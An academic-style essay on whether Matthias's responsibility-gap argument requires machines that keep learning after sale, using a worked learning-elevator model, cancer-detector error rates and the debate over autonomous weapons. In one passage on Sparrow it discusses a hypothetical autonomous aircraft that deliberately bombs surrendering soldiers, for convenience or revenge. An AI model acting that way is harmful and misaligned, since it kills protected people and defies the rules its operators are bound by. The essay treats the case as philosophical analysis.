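# Does the responsibility-gap argument for learning machines require learning after sale?

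## The argument and what it says about learning

A responsibility gap is a harm that a machine causes and for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) introduced the term for harms done by "learning automata", machines whose behaviour comes from learning and not only from rules that a programmer wrote. The paper has since become a standard starting point for debates about who is responsible for harm done by AI.

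Some of the machines Matthias had in mind, including an elevator, a Mars rover and a robot dog, keep learning after they leave the factory. Most AI models sold today stop learning before they are sold. If the argument only works for machines that keep learning, a maker can escape it by switching off the learning before sale, and the argument has little to do with most current AI. If it also works for machines that have stopped learning, the responsibility gap is much wider than these examples suggest.

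### Control, blame and foresight

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a Cambridge University Press handbook chapter, uses a laboratory accident to distinguish several senses of "responsible". A scientist who drops a tube of poison because a fly gets in her eye is causally responsible for the deaths that follow. She is morally responsible only if she is a fitting target for blame or punishment, as she would be if she had dropped it on purpose. She also has role responsibilities, such as checking her tubes for cracks, whether or not anything goes wrong. Responsibility gaps concern moral responsibility, and nobody doubts that the people who build a machine are among the causes of what it does.

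In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the control condition, the principle that a person is responsible only for what she could control. He borrows it from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza and makes knowledge part of it. In his version, a person has control only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among alternatives in the light of those facts. Other writers treat knowledge as a separate condition, as Porter (2021) does in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. Either way, a person has an excuse if she could not have known what a machine was about to do, but not if she should have known and didn't bother to find out.

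Blame is also different from legal liability, the duty to pay for damage, though Matthias mostly treats the two together. Under strict liability, the law makes someone pay whether or not she was at fault. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson 2014) mentions this as an obvious case of responsibility without control. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci 2021) classifies Matthias's gap as a gap in culpability, or blameworthiness, and points out that settling who pays does not settle who is responsible.

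A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called weights. In the most common kind of training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Engineers do not set the weights by hand and cannot tell from them how the network will behave, which is what people mean when they call a network opaque. The maker finds out how the network behaves by testing it on data that was not used in training, to see whether it generalizes, that is, whether it also behaves well on new inputs.

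The next stage is use, where Porter distinguishes two kinds of system. An offline system is "frozen" before deployment, and only a human can change its model afterwards. An online system keeps updating its own model in response to what it encounters. "Learning after sale" means online learning, in which use changes the machine's own weights or rules after it has left the maker.

We should also distinguish foreseeing a kind of error from foreseeing a particular instance of it. For example, a maker who has tested an alarm may know that it will go off wrongly in 3% of cases without knowing which ones. Porter counts a harm as foreseen if it falls within a known and accepted error rate. The Cambridge chapter similarly holds that the owner of a self-driving car cannot know when or where it will hit a cyclist, but she knows, or ought to know, that cars can do this.

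When Matthias writes about predicting a learning machine, he means predicting what it will do in a particular case. In a footnote he grants that a maker can predict such a machine statistically, and imagines knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their optimum. He dismisses the figure as no help with responsibility, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. This standard is demanding, since a manufacturer of brake pads cannot predict which pad will crack either. Matthias could reply that a cracked pad departs from its specification and so counts as the manufacturer's flaw, whereas a learning machine that makes a mistake may be working just as its maker designed it to.

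### The premises

That reply relies on his account of how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines, which is mostly about operating manuals. By specifying what a device will do in normal operation, the manufacturer lets the operator predict its behavior and so transfers control to the operator. If a candle burns down the house during normal use, its owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because exploding was never in the (unwritten) manual for candles. Nobody can write such a manual for a learning machine.

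Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if she had control over what caused it.
2. Control over a machine requires the ability to predict what it will do.
3. The makers of learning automata cannot predict what their machines will do.
4. Nobody else can predict it either.
5. So learning automata cause some harms for which it is fair to hold nobody responsible.

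Matthias claims only that nobody controls a growing class of machine actions well enough. Makers could still be to blame for many others.

Premise 2 looks too strong. A rider who cannot predict a nervous horse may still control it by pulling on the reins in time. Matthias deals with this by arguing that human supervision often fails as well. The machine may have information that its operator lacks, like a radar-based flight control system, or may be too fast to follow, like the computer that runs a nuclear power plant. Sometimes a human supervisor would cost too much. Premise 4 therefore has to cover a human's ability to step in as well as to predict.

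He also claims that giving up such machines is not a realistic option. This claim turns the conclusion into a social problem, because without it a society that disliked responsibility gaps could refuse to build the machines that cause them.

### How the programmer loses control

Most of the article's technical material supports premise 3, the prediction premise. Matthias defends it by describing a series of techniques, each of which takes some control away from the programmer.

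At the start, the programmer is a coder. She writes every statement of the program herself, in a language like C, and can inspect all of the machine's memory at any moment. If something goes wrong, the mistake is hers, and she can find the line and change it.

With logic-based languages and expert systems, such as programs that diagnose faults in motors, the programmer no longer controls the order of execution. She supplies facts and rules, and the software searches for conclusions by a route she may not know. Matthias does not think this is a big problem, because the facts and rules remain readable and the programmer can correct them.

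Neural networks replace the readable form with a matrix of weights, which may be very large. The maker can feed in test patterns and observe the outputs, but she cannot look up what the network has stored or, "even more importantly" for Matthias, see what it has failed to store. In his account, she does this testing after training is over, so the machine at that stage is what people would now call a frozen model.

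Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from the results of its own actions, removes the line between training and use. As Matthias describes it, the system explores in the very place where it has to work. Testing it is no longer much help, because the thing under test keeps changing. A mathematical proof that the system will reach optimal behaviour eventually is no help with the mistakes it makes on the way, and the maker has to permit those mistakes, since they are how it learns. (This fits his elevator better than it fits reinforcement learning in general. Makers now routinely do the trial and error in-house and freeze the result before anyone buys it.)

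Genetic methods breed solutions by variation and selection. A program for crossing a maze might begin as random strings of "left" and "right", and the more successful strings reproduce. The maker still chooses the alphabet and what its symbols mean. In genetic programming, the programs themselves evolve, and Matthias thinks the maker then loses even this control. But genetic programming may not leave the maker with less control than a neural network does, since a patient engineer could at least read the evolved program.

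The last group he discusses is autonomous agents, software or robots that act without supervision and far from their makers. His examples include space vehicles, missile targeting systems and programs that index the internet. If an agent goes wrong, its creator may not hear about it until it is too late to intervene.

By the end of the series, the prediction premise has four supports: opaque weights, learning during operation, programs written by machines, and action in open environments out of the maker's sight. Only learning during operation requires the machine to change after sale. A network's weights are as opaque before the sale as after it. The maker can evolve a program in the laboratory and ship it unaltered. A program can index the internet for years under the same rules. The fourth support combines a claim about distance with a claim about openness, and only the latter bears on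 prediction. Distance prevents the maker from intervening, while openness means she cannot list beforehand what the machine will meet.

### Three senses of "requires"

The question of whether the argument requires learning after sale could concern Matthias's text, the argument's logic, or the strength of the conclusion that logic supports.

Matthias's definition of learning machines is the best textual evidence that the argument requires learning after sale. After presenting his examples, he writes that the rules by which these machines act "are not fixed during the production process" and that the machine itself can change them while it operates, which he says is what machine learning is. Read literally, this definition excludes a frozen model, so the argument does not apply to it. His conclusion also supports this reading, since it describes machines that no longer separate training from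 operation. The abstract of a later chapter, Matthias (2009), *From coder to creator*, likewise describes machines that "learn during operation" and so keep changing their original behaviour. Johnson quotes the 2004 definition and takes the challenge to come from agents that learn as they operate. She pairs it with a passage by the philosopher Robert Sparrow on autonomous weapons, which also depends on a system that learns from its experience and surroundings.

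Later in the 2004 article, though, Matthias writes that the programmer hands part of her control to the environment, and that this is "particularly true for machines which continue to learn and adapt" where they operate. The word "particularly" implies that this is also true, to a lesser degree, of learning machines that do not continue to learn. His survey includes such machines, namely neural networks whose training is finished. He also describes one of his four main examples, a lung-cancer classifier, without saying that it learns in use.

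The definition and the survey are inconsistent, probably because the definition suits the rover and the elevator and Matthias did not keep to it when he discussed the engineering. The name "learning automaton" doesn't settle whether the learning must happen after sale. Engineers use it for a narrower class of devices, which choose among actions with probabilities that they update from feedback. Ünsal's *Stochastic Learning Automata* defines learning as any permanent change in behaviour that results from past experience, and both training before sale and learning after it meet that definition.

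Later restatements also divide over whether the gap depends on learning after sale. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) attributes the gap to systems built to "constantly learn and adapt". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* instead summarises Matthias's argument as one about growing complexity and shrinking direct control, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to AI agents because developers cannot predict what an agent will do. Neither summary relies on learning after sale. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further, arguing that responsibility gaps also arise with systems that do not learn, and that learning sometimes only makes them worse. Porter, too, holds that online learning makes foresight harder than it already was. These readings do not prove what Matthias meant, but many careful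 readers have found an argument in his article that does not require learning after sale.

The argument's validity does not depend on learning after sale, because none of the five steps above mentions when the learning happens. If "frozen model" replaces "learning automaton" throughout, the conclusion still follows from the premises, but the premises may no longer be true. The argument's success for frozen models then depends on whether their makers are also unable to predict their behavior, and this depends on how strong the other three supports are.

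The question of strength comes from two words in Matthias's abstract, which has it that the manufacturer is "in principle" unable to predict the machine. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) repeats the claim in that form. Does it survive if the weights stay fixed? A little notation helps. Write $w$ for the weights and $x_t$ for the input at time $t$. A frozen model's output is

$$y_t = f(w, x_t)$$

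and the maker has both $f$ and $w$ on the day of sale. A machine that learns after sale has weights that move, according to some update rule $U$ and whatever feedback $r_t$ it receives:

$$y_t = f(w_t, x_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = U(w_t, x_t, r_t)$$

The maker of the learning machine has $f$, $U$ and the starting weights. Randomness aside, she could compute everything the machine will ever do if she had the full list of future inputs and feedback. The maker of the frozen model could do the same for his. Neither has the list, so in this strict sense learning after sale doesn't make the machine less predictable.

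Learning after sale does mean that test results can go out of date. A frozen model that gives a harmless answer to some input in the laboratory will give the same answer to that input in the field, but a learning machine's answer depends on everything that has happened to it since the test. With $n$ possible inputs, a complete test of the frozen model takes $n$ trials, whereas after $t$ steps the learning machine may have been through any of $n^t$ histories, not counting differences in feedback. If "in principle" means that no test of the finished product could settle how it will later respond to a given input, then a machine must learn after sale to be unpredictable in principle, and the frozen model is unpredictable only in practice.

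A machine that is unpredictable only in practice can still be very hard to predict. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 3,010 zeros, which is far too many to test. The control condition concerns what a person could have known, and it is hard to see why she should lose her excuse because a test exists that no one could finish. Matthias himself sets aside the debate about determinism because his subject is the practical problems a society faces in assigning responsibility. For that purpose, unpredictability in practice seems to be enough, provided that it is real and that sampling the inputs sensibly would not have revealed the danger.

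### The forecast

Matthias also predicted that useful machines "will have to learn during operation", because their surroundings will keep changing and because simpler, "statically programmed" machines cannot handle tasks like traffic control or automated medical diagnosis. If he was right, the question about frozen models would have little practical importance, since hardly anyone would want one.

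He was right that hand-written rules would not be enough. But his contrast leaves out machines that learn first and then stop, although he had described one in his pages on neural networks. Machines of this kind became common, and Porter observed in 2021 that most autonomous systems used offline models.

The forecast is better supported where conditions change over time. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The prediction models had to learn from each new configuration while retaining what they had learned from the old ones, and methods designed for this reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Those alternatives included online learning, so the result is better evidence for updating models than for letting them modify themselves continuously. Vendors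 have also begun to sell the capacity to adapt. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature from MVTec Software for adapting models to changing production environments.

Since some machines learn after sale and others do not, the prediction premise can be tested by comparing machines that lack different features said to support it. An elevator that learns in its building learns after sale, but it meets a narrow range of situations. A cancer detector that its maker froze before sale has opaque weights, but it takes a narrow kind of input and does not learn in use. Language models with fixed weights face an open environment, since people can type anything into them, and an agent that keeps notes can change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Real products rarely differ in only one respect, so no single comparison will isolate the effect of one feature.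 But if makers can foresee what frozen machines do when the inputs are narrow, and cannot when the inputs are open, then the premise depends on open inputs rather than on learning after sale.

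## An elevator that learns in its building

Matthias's clearest example of learning after sale is an elevator in a high-rise office building. Its control system analyses the building's traffic and adjusts its own settings to shorten the waits. One day it leaves an important executive waiting on floor 34 for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. In the manufacturer's defence, Matthias argues that it would be unjust to blame it for this wait, because the elevator had changed its own parameters since installation and nobody at the factory could still predict or control what it would do in a given situation.

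Adaptive elevators were already in regular use in 2004, and Matthias cites products by Otis and Schindler. To show why they have to learn on site, he describes a tower with ninety floors, sixteen elevators and a week-long conference on floor 34. Idle cars should wait at that floor only during the conference, which no engineer at the factory could have known about.

The Mars rover and the robot dog are variants of the same example. The rover films the ground it crosses and stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, so that it can avoid similarly difficult ground later. When it falls into a hole, its programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the rover acted on facts it had collected on Mars. For the dog, Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's AIBO, which went on sale in 1999. It tunes its own walk, learns that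 galloping saves battery power, and collides with a small child.

The elevator is the best of the three for testing the argument, because a stripped-down version is simple enough to calculate.

### Learning by trial and error

Take an elevator with one car, which only has to decide where to wait when nobody is calling it. It can park in the lobby or at floor 34. For each floor it stores one number $Q$, its estimate of how many seconds the next passenger will wait if the car parks there. After each idle period it observes the actual wait $d$ and moves the estimate for that floor a tenth of the way towards it:

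$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1\,(d - Q)$$

The car usually parks at the floor with the lower estimate. If it always did so, it would never detect that the other floor had become better, so in 10% of idle periods it picks one of the two floors at random. Half of those picks are the better floor, so once its estimates have settled, the car parks at the worse floor in 5% of idle periods, or about 50 in 1,000.

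The maker can work this out before she sells any elevators. She can also work out that the count will be between 36 and 64 in about 19 out of 20 runs of 1,000 idle periods. But she cannot predict whether the car will be at the wrong floor when the executive calls it at 9:40 next Tuesday.

These errors don't come from a bug. Matthias thinks they conflict with the traditional view that correctly built technology makes no errors, and that any error is therefore the programmer's.

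Suppose the conference begins. Until then, passengers waited 20 seconds when the car parked in the lobby and 40 when it parked at floor 34, and the elevator's estimates matched. During the conference, the waits are 40 seconds from the lobby and 10 from floor 34. The car keeps parking in the lobby, and its estimate for the lobby rises from 20 towards 40. Its estimate for floor 34 doesn't change until a random pick sends it there. One such visit lowers that estimate to 37, and the lobby estimate passes it after 19 slow waits. After two visits, 12 slow waits are enough. The chance that the car doesn't visit floor 34 in the first twenty idle periods is about one in three ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Two identical elevators with identical traffic can therefore switch to parking at floor 34 at different times.

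When the guests go home, the car may keep parking at floor 34 for another twenty or so idle periods, because its estimates still reflect last week's traffic. The 5% figure does not cover these errors. Their number depends on how often the building's traffic changes, which the maker doesn't know.

If someone installs the same product in a building with a busy canteen on floor 34, its permanent parking spot may become that floor. The two elevators were identical when they left the factory. A month later, one parks in the lobby and the other on floor 34, and neither has malfunctioned.

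None of this can leave anyone waiting half an hour, though, because the longest wait in the two-floor version is 40 seconds, whatever the elevator has learned. Matthias's elevator must also assign cars to calls, which makes a half-hour wait possible for a reason that has little to do with learning. He describes its goal as minimal overall waiting time for its users. Leaving one person on floor 34 for half an hour adds 1,800 seconds to the total. If ignoring that call saves four seconds for each of 500 other passengers, the total still falls by 200 seconds. An elevator that minimized total waiting time perfectly would therefore leave that person waiting, whether it had learned to do so or an engineer had programmed it by hand.

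The maker chose that goal. She could also have added a fixed rule, outside the part that learns, that each call must get a car within five minutes. If she carelessly left it out, she may well be to blame, and then the example contains no responsibility gap.

Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, objects to this kind of move. People who worry about responsibility gaps ask who is responsible for a bad outcome when someone uses the machine, and it isn't enough to point out that somebody had duties when designing it. This is fair, but with the elevator it is a short step from duties in design to responsibility for the outcome. A builder who carelessly leaves out a railing is to blame when someone falls, and a designer who carelessly leaves out a limit on waiting times seems similarly to blame for a long wait. Matthias's argument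 would be stronger with an elevator that has the five-minute rule and every other sensible precaution, and still makes somebody four minutes late for something important.

### Rates and occasions

In this improved case, the maker knows how often exploratory errors will occur but not when. Matthias does not consider this enough, because a rate is not a guarantee.

He also says that the manufacturer could not have "predicted or averted" the executive's wait, but these are separate claims. The maker could not have predicted the wait, but if a random pick caused it, she could have averted it by making the elevator explore less, or only at night. She could also replace the random picks with a fixed schedule, so that in every twentieth idle period the car parks at the floor with the higher estimate. This elevator would explore as much as the original, and the maker would know in advance exactly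 when, so learning by trial and error doesn't require unpredictable errors.

Exploring less slows adaptation. With random picks in 10% of idle periods, the car takes twenty idle periods on average to make its first visit to floor 34. If the maker cuts the random picks to 1%, the settled elevator stands at the worse floor only 5 times in 1,000, but the first visit takes 200 idle periods on average. For a car that idles a hundred times a day, that is two days of a five-day conference. The maker decides how many errors to accept for faster adaptation, and she knows roughly how much one changes with the other. This looks like a kind of control, though not over any particular trip.

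People also expect this kind of control of other engineers. Oimann summarises an example by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in which engineers must build a bridge to a required level of reliability. If the bridge fails under conditions it should have withstood, at least one person is responsible. If it fails in a once-in-a-century rainstorm that it was never required to withstand, perhaps nobody is. Simpson and Müller want to treat harm by learning weapons the same way. Sebastian Köhler, whom Oimann also discusses, compares AI systems to trained animals such as police dogs. If someone has taken all due care with such an animal and it still does harm, he would call this an accident and not a moral problem.

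On this view, Matthias may be right that nobody is to blame for the late arrival, but wrong to see this as a threat to morality. His own article contains a similar case with no learning. A technician on Earth remotely steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. If the elevator's remaining errors are like this, they fit the definition of a responsibility gap but are also ordinary accidents.

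Matthias would have a stronger defence if he argued that the elevator's maker may lack a reliable error rate, rather than that the rate is no guarantee. Statistics don't guarantee anything about bridges either, but engineers can usually estimate how often a bridge of a certain design will fail. The maker can do this for exploratory errors, because she set their rate herself. She can't do it for errors that come from outdated estimates unless she knows how the building's traffic will change. She could measure two hundred buildings and assume that the next one will be similar (cancer detectors show how far such test results can be trusted elsewhere), but if it is different, she has no reliable error rate for it.

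Nagenborg and colleagues, whose position Johnson describes, would hold the engineers responsible even then, because engineers have a professional duty to answer for risky products. This position rejects the control condition, so it conflicts with Matthias's first premise but not with his claim about prediction.

### Rewriting the learner with fixed rules

Matthias's definition of machine learning depends on the machine changing its own rules while it operates. But any such machine can be rewritten as one whose rules never change.

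In the notation used earlier, the elevator acts by $y_t = f(w_t, x_t)$ and updates itself by $w_{t+1} = U(w_t, x_t, r_t)$. Here $w_t$ is the pair of estimates, $f$ is the rule for choosing a floor, $U$ is the rule for moving an estimate a tenth of the way, and $r_t$ is the feedback, that is, the observed wait. Start with the factory settings $w_0$ and apply the update twice:

$$w_1 = U(w_0, x_0, r_0)$$

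$$w_2 = U\big(U(w_0, x_0, r_0),\, x_1, r_1\big)$$

Continuing in this way removes every later $w$ from the formula. If $h_t = (x_0, r_0, \dots, x_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$ is everything that has happened to the elevator before time $t$, then

$$y_t = F(w_0, h_t, x_t)$$

The function $F$ is built entirely out of $f$ and $U$, which the maker fixed before the sale, and it stays the same for as long as the elevator runs. (This assumes that the elevator is deterministic. If it picks floors at random, add the results of the random draws to its history.)

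So whether the elevator has changed its rules or applied the same rules to more data depends partly on how we describe it. For the rover, the second description is the natural one, because after a month on Mars it has the same program as before and a longer list of pictures. If a longer list counts as a change of rules, then a navigation device that stores its owner's favourite addresses also changes its rules.

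The maker knows $F$ and $w_0$ but not $h_t$. Torben Swoboda makes this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a chapter in Müller's edited volume *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*, and adds that even the order of the experiences can matter. For example, if the elevator's estimate for the lobby is 20 and it observes a wait of 10 seconds and then one of 40, the estimate goes to 19 and then to 21.1. If it observes the same waits in the opposite order, the estimate goes to 22 and then to 20.8. If the estimate for floor 34 is 21, the car moves upstairs in the first case and stays in the lobby in the second.

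IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* quotes Jain's definition of "emergent autonomy", which includes similar sources of uncertainty. A robot has emergent autonomy if its behaviour depends on sensor data, which can be unpredictable, and on probabilistic reasoning that it uses to learn and correct errors. Neither this definition nor the formula for $F$ requires the machine to rewrite anything we would naturally call a rule.

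What defeats prediction, then, is dependence on a history that the maker doesn't know. This can't be the whole explanation, however. The maker of banking software cannot predict any customer's balance next year, since it depends on deposits and withdrawals that nobody has made yet. This bothers no one, because the software will only ever add and subtract, whatever the history. The two-floor elevator is nearly as harmless: no history can make it do anything except park at one of two floors. The unknown history becomes a serious problem when $F$ is so complicated that the maker cannot rule out a history that leads to something terrible. A large neural network that learns from open surroundings is like this. (A machine with fixed weights can depend on its history too, if its input includes notes about the past.)

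Learning after sale still makes a practical difference, because it makes test results go out of date and copies of the product diverge. With a frozen product, the maker can learn about every copy by testing one or by studying a failure in one building. Learning elevators with different histories can behave differently. When someone complains about one, the engineer has to look at that elevator's own estimates, and she may learn little from them about the elevator across the street. She could restore the factory settings, but this would erase the useful things the elevator has learned along with the fault.

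Because of these problems, predicting an elevator's behavior takes more work, and the maker can do part of that work by logging what each elevator does and reinspecting it from time to time. The amount of work still matters for responsibility, because the control condition depends on what she could reasonably have known, and few people would expect a company to retest every elevator every morning.

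### Sparrow's weapons and Swoboda's reply

A missed meeting is a small harm, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies much the same argument to autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. In his example, the aircraft does this deliberately, not through a targeting error, perhaps because guarding the prisoners would have been too great a burden, or perhaps to avenge other robots. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime.

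Sparrow would blame the programmers only if they had been negligent, and he gives two reasons why they might not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. Also, a weapon that "learns from its experience and surroundings" may make decisions that reflect these more than its original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepts a risk, as when ordering artillery fire, but Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer once the weapon really chooses its own targets. The machine cannot be punished either, because it cannot suffer. Since Sparrow believes that someone must be able to answer for deaths in a just war, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias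 had dismissed this solution as unrealistic.

Sparrow's argument depends on more than unpredictability. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, and notes that sending a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than dropping a bomb. Whoever sends the child still doesn't control what the child does. For Sparrow, the programmers lose responsibility partly because the machine acts on ends and reasons of its own. The elevator has nothing like this, since its two stored numbers are hardly reasons.

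Swoboda replies with a more concrete example, a weapon that uses a neural network to sort people into legitimate and illegitimate targets. In his simplified version, a single programmer makes all the decisions. She chooses which features the network should use, such as whether a person carries a gun or has raised their hands. She then trains and tests the network until she is satisfied with its accuracy.

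The weapon doesn't have to keep learning after that, and Swoboda thinks it shouldn't, because it might learn something worse. Since the programmer decides whether it keeps learning, he would hold her responsible if she lets it learn in the field. He also argues that she can predict its behaviour in the way that matters for responsibility, using Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between local and non-local behaviour. We can predict that a strong chess program will choose moves that improve its chance of winning, even though we can't predict the individual moves. Similarly, the programmer can know something about the weapon's overall, or non-local, behaviour without knowing whether it will attack a particular object. According to the abstract of *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, her control over the learning and her ability to predict non-local behaviour are enough to make her responsible.

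The part about control is convincing as advice to weapon designers. Miller (2025), who treats control as a matter of degree, suggests that a self-learning weapon may be only slightly unpredictable if it cannot update itself during a mission. An army could let it learn between missions and test it again before the next one. An elevator could also learn only overnight, although it would then miss changes during the day. An elevator that never learned in its building would serve the conference badly, so it is reasonable to let it learn. A person who makes a reasonable decision isn't automatically to blame for everything that follows from it.

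Swoboda's own definition of control creates a further difficulty. He says that a person controls an event only if she can guarantee that it doesn't happen. By switching off the learning, the programmer guarantees that the weapon won't learn anything bad in the field, but not that it will spare surrendering soldiers, because the trained network may already misclassify some of them. Swoboda admits that a weapon which has stopped learning can still kill illegitimate targets, and that nobody can predict which ones. He uses this to object that Sparrow's argument, if it covers only weapons that learn in use, leaves out others that may be just as dangerous. This is a good objection, but it also means that a programmer who controls the learning controls only some of the weapon's errors.

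Swoboda's argument therefore depends mostly on non-local prediction, which works better for machines that learn in use than one might expect. The elevator's estimates change, but the goal of short waits, which the maker built into the way it learns, does not. The robot dog is an even better example for Swoboda. Matthias asks whether its collision with the child was unforeseeable. A maker who knows that the dog will look for the gait that uses the least battery power, and who briefly considers fast gaits in a home with children, can foresee this kind of accident quite easily.

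Swoboda's reply is much weaker against the robot that takes revenge. The programmer in his argument predicts what the weapon will do by knowing its goals, but Sparrow describes a machine that in some sense chooses its own goals.

Non-local prediction is informative about a strong chess program because the program nearly always wins, but it may reveal very little about an ordinary classifier. Suppose a weapon classifies 98% of people correctly. If tests have shown the programmer that it mistakes raised hands for raised rifles in poor light, she has foreseen the kind of harm and has no excuse when it happens. If she knows only the 98% figure, she knows that the weapon will misclassify people, but not who they will be or in what circumstances, and she may not know what to do differently apart from refusing to release it. She can be in this position whether or not the weapon keeps learning.

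## Cancer detectors that stop learning before sale

Matthias's lung-cancer example works just as well if the machine stopped learning before anyone used it. The machine examines microscope images of cells from needle biopsies. Matthias imagines it being used in poor rural areas that have no experienced pathologist, where it will sometimes report cancer in a healthy patient. A false positive can cause the patient great financial and emotional trouble, though it is not immediately life-threatening, so Matthias asks who is responsible for it.

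He took the machine from a real research project. *Lung cancer cell identification based on artificial neural network ensembles* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2002) describes a program in which several neural networks vote on each cell. In the first round, each network labels the cell "normal" or "cancer", and the program accepts "normal" only if they all agree. Otherwise, a second group of networks chooses between "normal" and four types of lung cancer, and the program accepts the most common answer.

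The unanimity rule makes missed cancers rarer and false alarms more common. Suppose five networks vote, and each one calls 10% of cancer cells normal and 10% of normal cells cancerous. If they make their mistakes independently, all five will miss about one cancer cell in 100,000 ($0.1^5$), but at least one will raise a false alarm on 41% of normal cells ($1-0.9^5$). Networks trained for the same task on similar images tend to share mistakes, so the benefit is smaller in practice.

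The later round can still classify a cell as normal, so it can correct some of the false alarms. It can also wrongly clear a cancer cell that the opening round had flagged. Matthias writes in a footnote that the system always assumes cancer when in doubt, but this is true only of the opening round.

According to *Lung Cancer Prediction Using Neural Network Ensemble with Histogram of Oriented Gradient*, which applies a similar method to genetic data, Zhou's system had an average error of 11.6%, against 45.5% for a single network. Voting therefore removed about three quarters of the errors. Zhou and colleagues also report a low rate of missed cancers, which they consider important for saving lives. But Matthias's example is about false alarms, and the 11.6% figure doesn't show how many errors were of that kind.

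*Clinical application of image processing and neural network in cytopathological diagnosis* (2003) reports separate figures for the two kinds of error in another lung-cancer system of the time, which was tried on 512 biopsies. In 362 of these cases the patient later had surgery, which showed whether the diagnosis was right. The system recognised 291 of 307 cancers (94.8%) and correctly cleared 50 of the 55 patients who had none (90.9%). With only five false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 20%.

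### Excusing the programmer

Matthias argues that the programmer of the cancer detector did the best she could by preventing false negatives as far as possible. He concludes that she cannot justly be held responsible for the remaining errors if the machine's limitations are "clearly known beforehand". In footnotes he adds that no machine is infallible, that she was right to shift the errors towards the less dangerous kind, and that society as a whole chooses to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

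He excuses the elevator's manufacturer because it could not have known what the elevator would do, but he excuses the detector's programmer because everyone knew what the detector would do. The programmer predicted the false positives and accepted more of them in exchange for fewer missed cancers.

The example therefore gives little support to his general claim, which rests on a lack of control. It may well describe a harm for which nobody is to blame, but the same excuse would apply to a chemical blood test with no software in it, and hardly anyone thinks that blood tests threaten our moral framework. If the maker prints the test's false-positive rate on the leaflet, and doctors reasonably decide that the test is still worth using, some healthy people will be badly frightened by a false result, and that may be nobody's fault.

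Matthias could reply that the programmer foresees the kind of error but not the instance, so she is excused for the kind because the limits were published and for the instance because she couldn't predict it. She would be to blame only if she hid the limits, or could have discovered them and didn't bother to. This position is sensible, and people judge drug makers in roughly the same way. But it makes responsibility depend on how much a maker could have found out and whether she told anyone, not on whether her machine learns.

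Matthias's account of operating manuals makes the operator responsible for a machine that works as specified. A detector with a published rate of false positives is working as specified when it produces one, so the clinic would be responsible for that error. Matthias avoids this result by pointing out that the clinic has nobody who can check the diagnosis. He writes that a clinic with an expert wouldn't need the machine.

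But an expert doesn't have to check every sample. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer, with a machine as accurate as the one in the 2003 trial. It would flag about 95 of the people with cancer and 82 of those without. The clinic could send these 177 samples to a pathologist in the city, who would have less than a fifth of the samples to read and would catch most of the false alarms before anyone had surgery. (About five people with cancer would still go home with a clean result.) A clinic that could afford this and didn't do it might well be to blame for an unnecessary operation.

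### What a test can show

The programmer's excuse works only if she knows the machine's limits, and with an opaque network she learns them by testing. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, examine how much a maker can learn from testing. They reply to Matthias and reject his use of the control condition, but agree that makers may be unable to predict exactly what their machines will do.

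They begin with a theory that offers something close to a guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this theory, a program learns a rule from examples that come at random from a fixed source. The rule is approximately correct if it gets at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of new cases from that source wrong. A problem counts as learnable if a program can achieve

$$\Pr[\text{error on new cases} \le \varepsilon] \ge 1-\delta$$

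for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, using a reasonable amount of computation. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for example, the program has at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that is wrong no more than 1% of the time. A maker might like to print that in the manual.

Marino and Tamburrini give several reasons why she usually can't. Some simple-looking families of rules are not learnable in this sense, such as rules that join two lists of conditions with an "or" ("large and dark, or round and pale"). But this result depends on an unproved conjecture about computation and applies only if the program's answer must take the same form, so it is weaker than it sounds. Their other reasons seem more important in practice. The theory assumes that the program's candidate rules include one close to the truth, which nobody can check for a task like recognising tigers in photographs,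 because nobody can write down the true rule. It also assumes correct labels, whereas real training data may include a few tigers labelled "not a tiger".

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only how often the rule fails, not how badly. Marino and Tamburrini point out that the theory does not rule out disastrous failures, even if they are rare.

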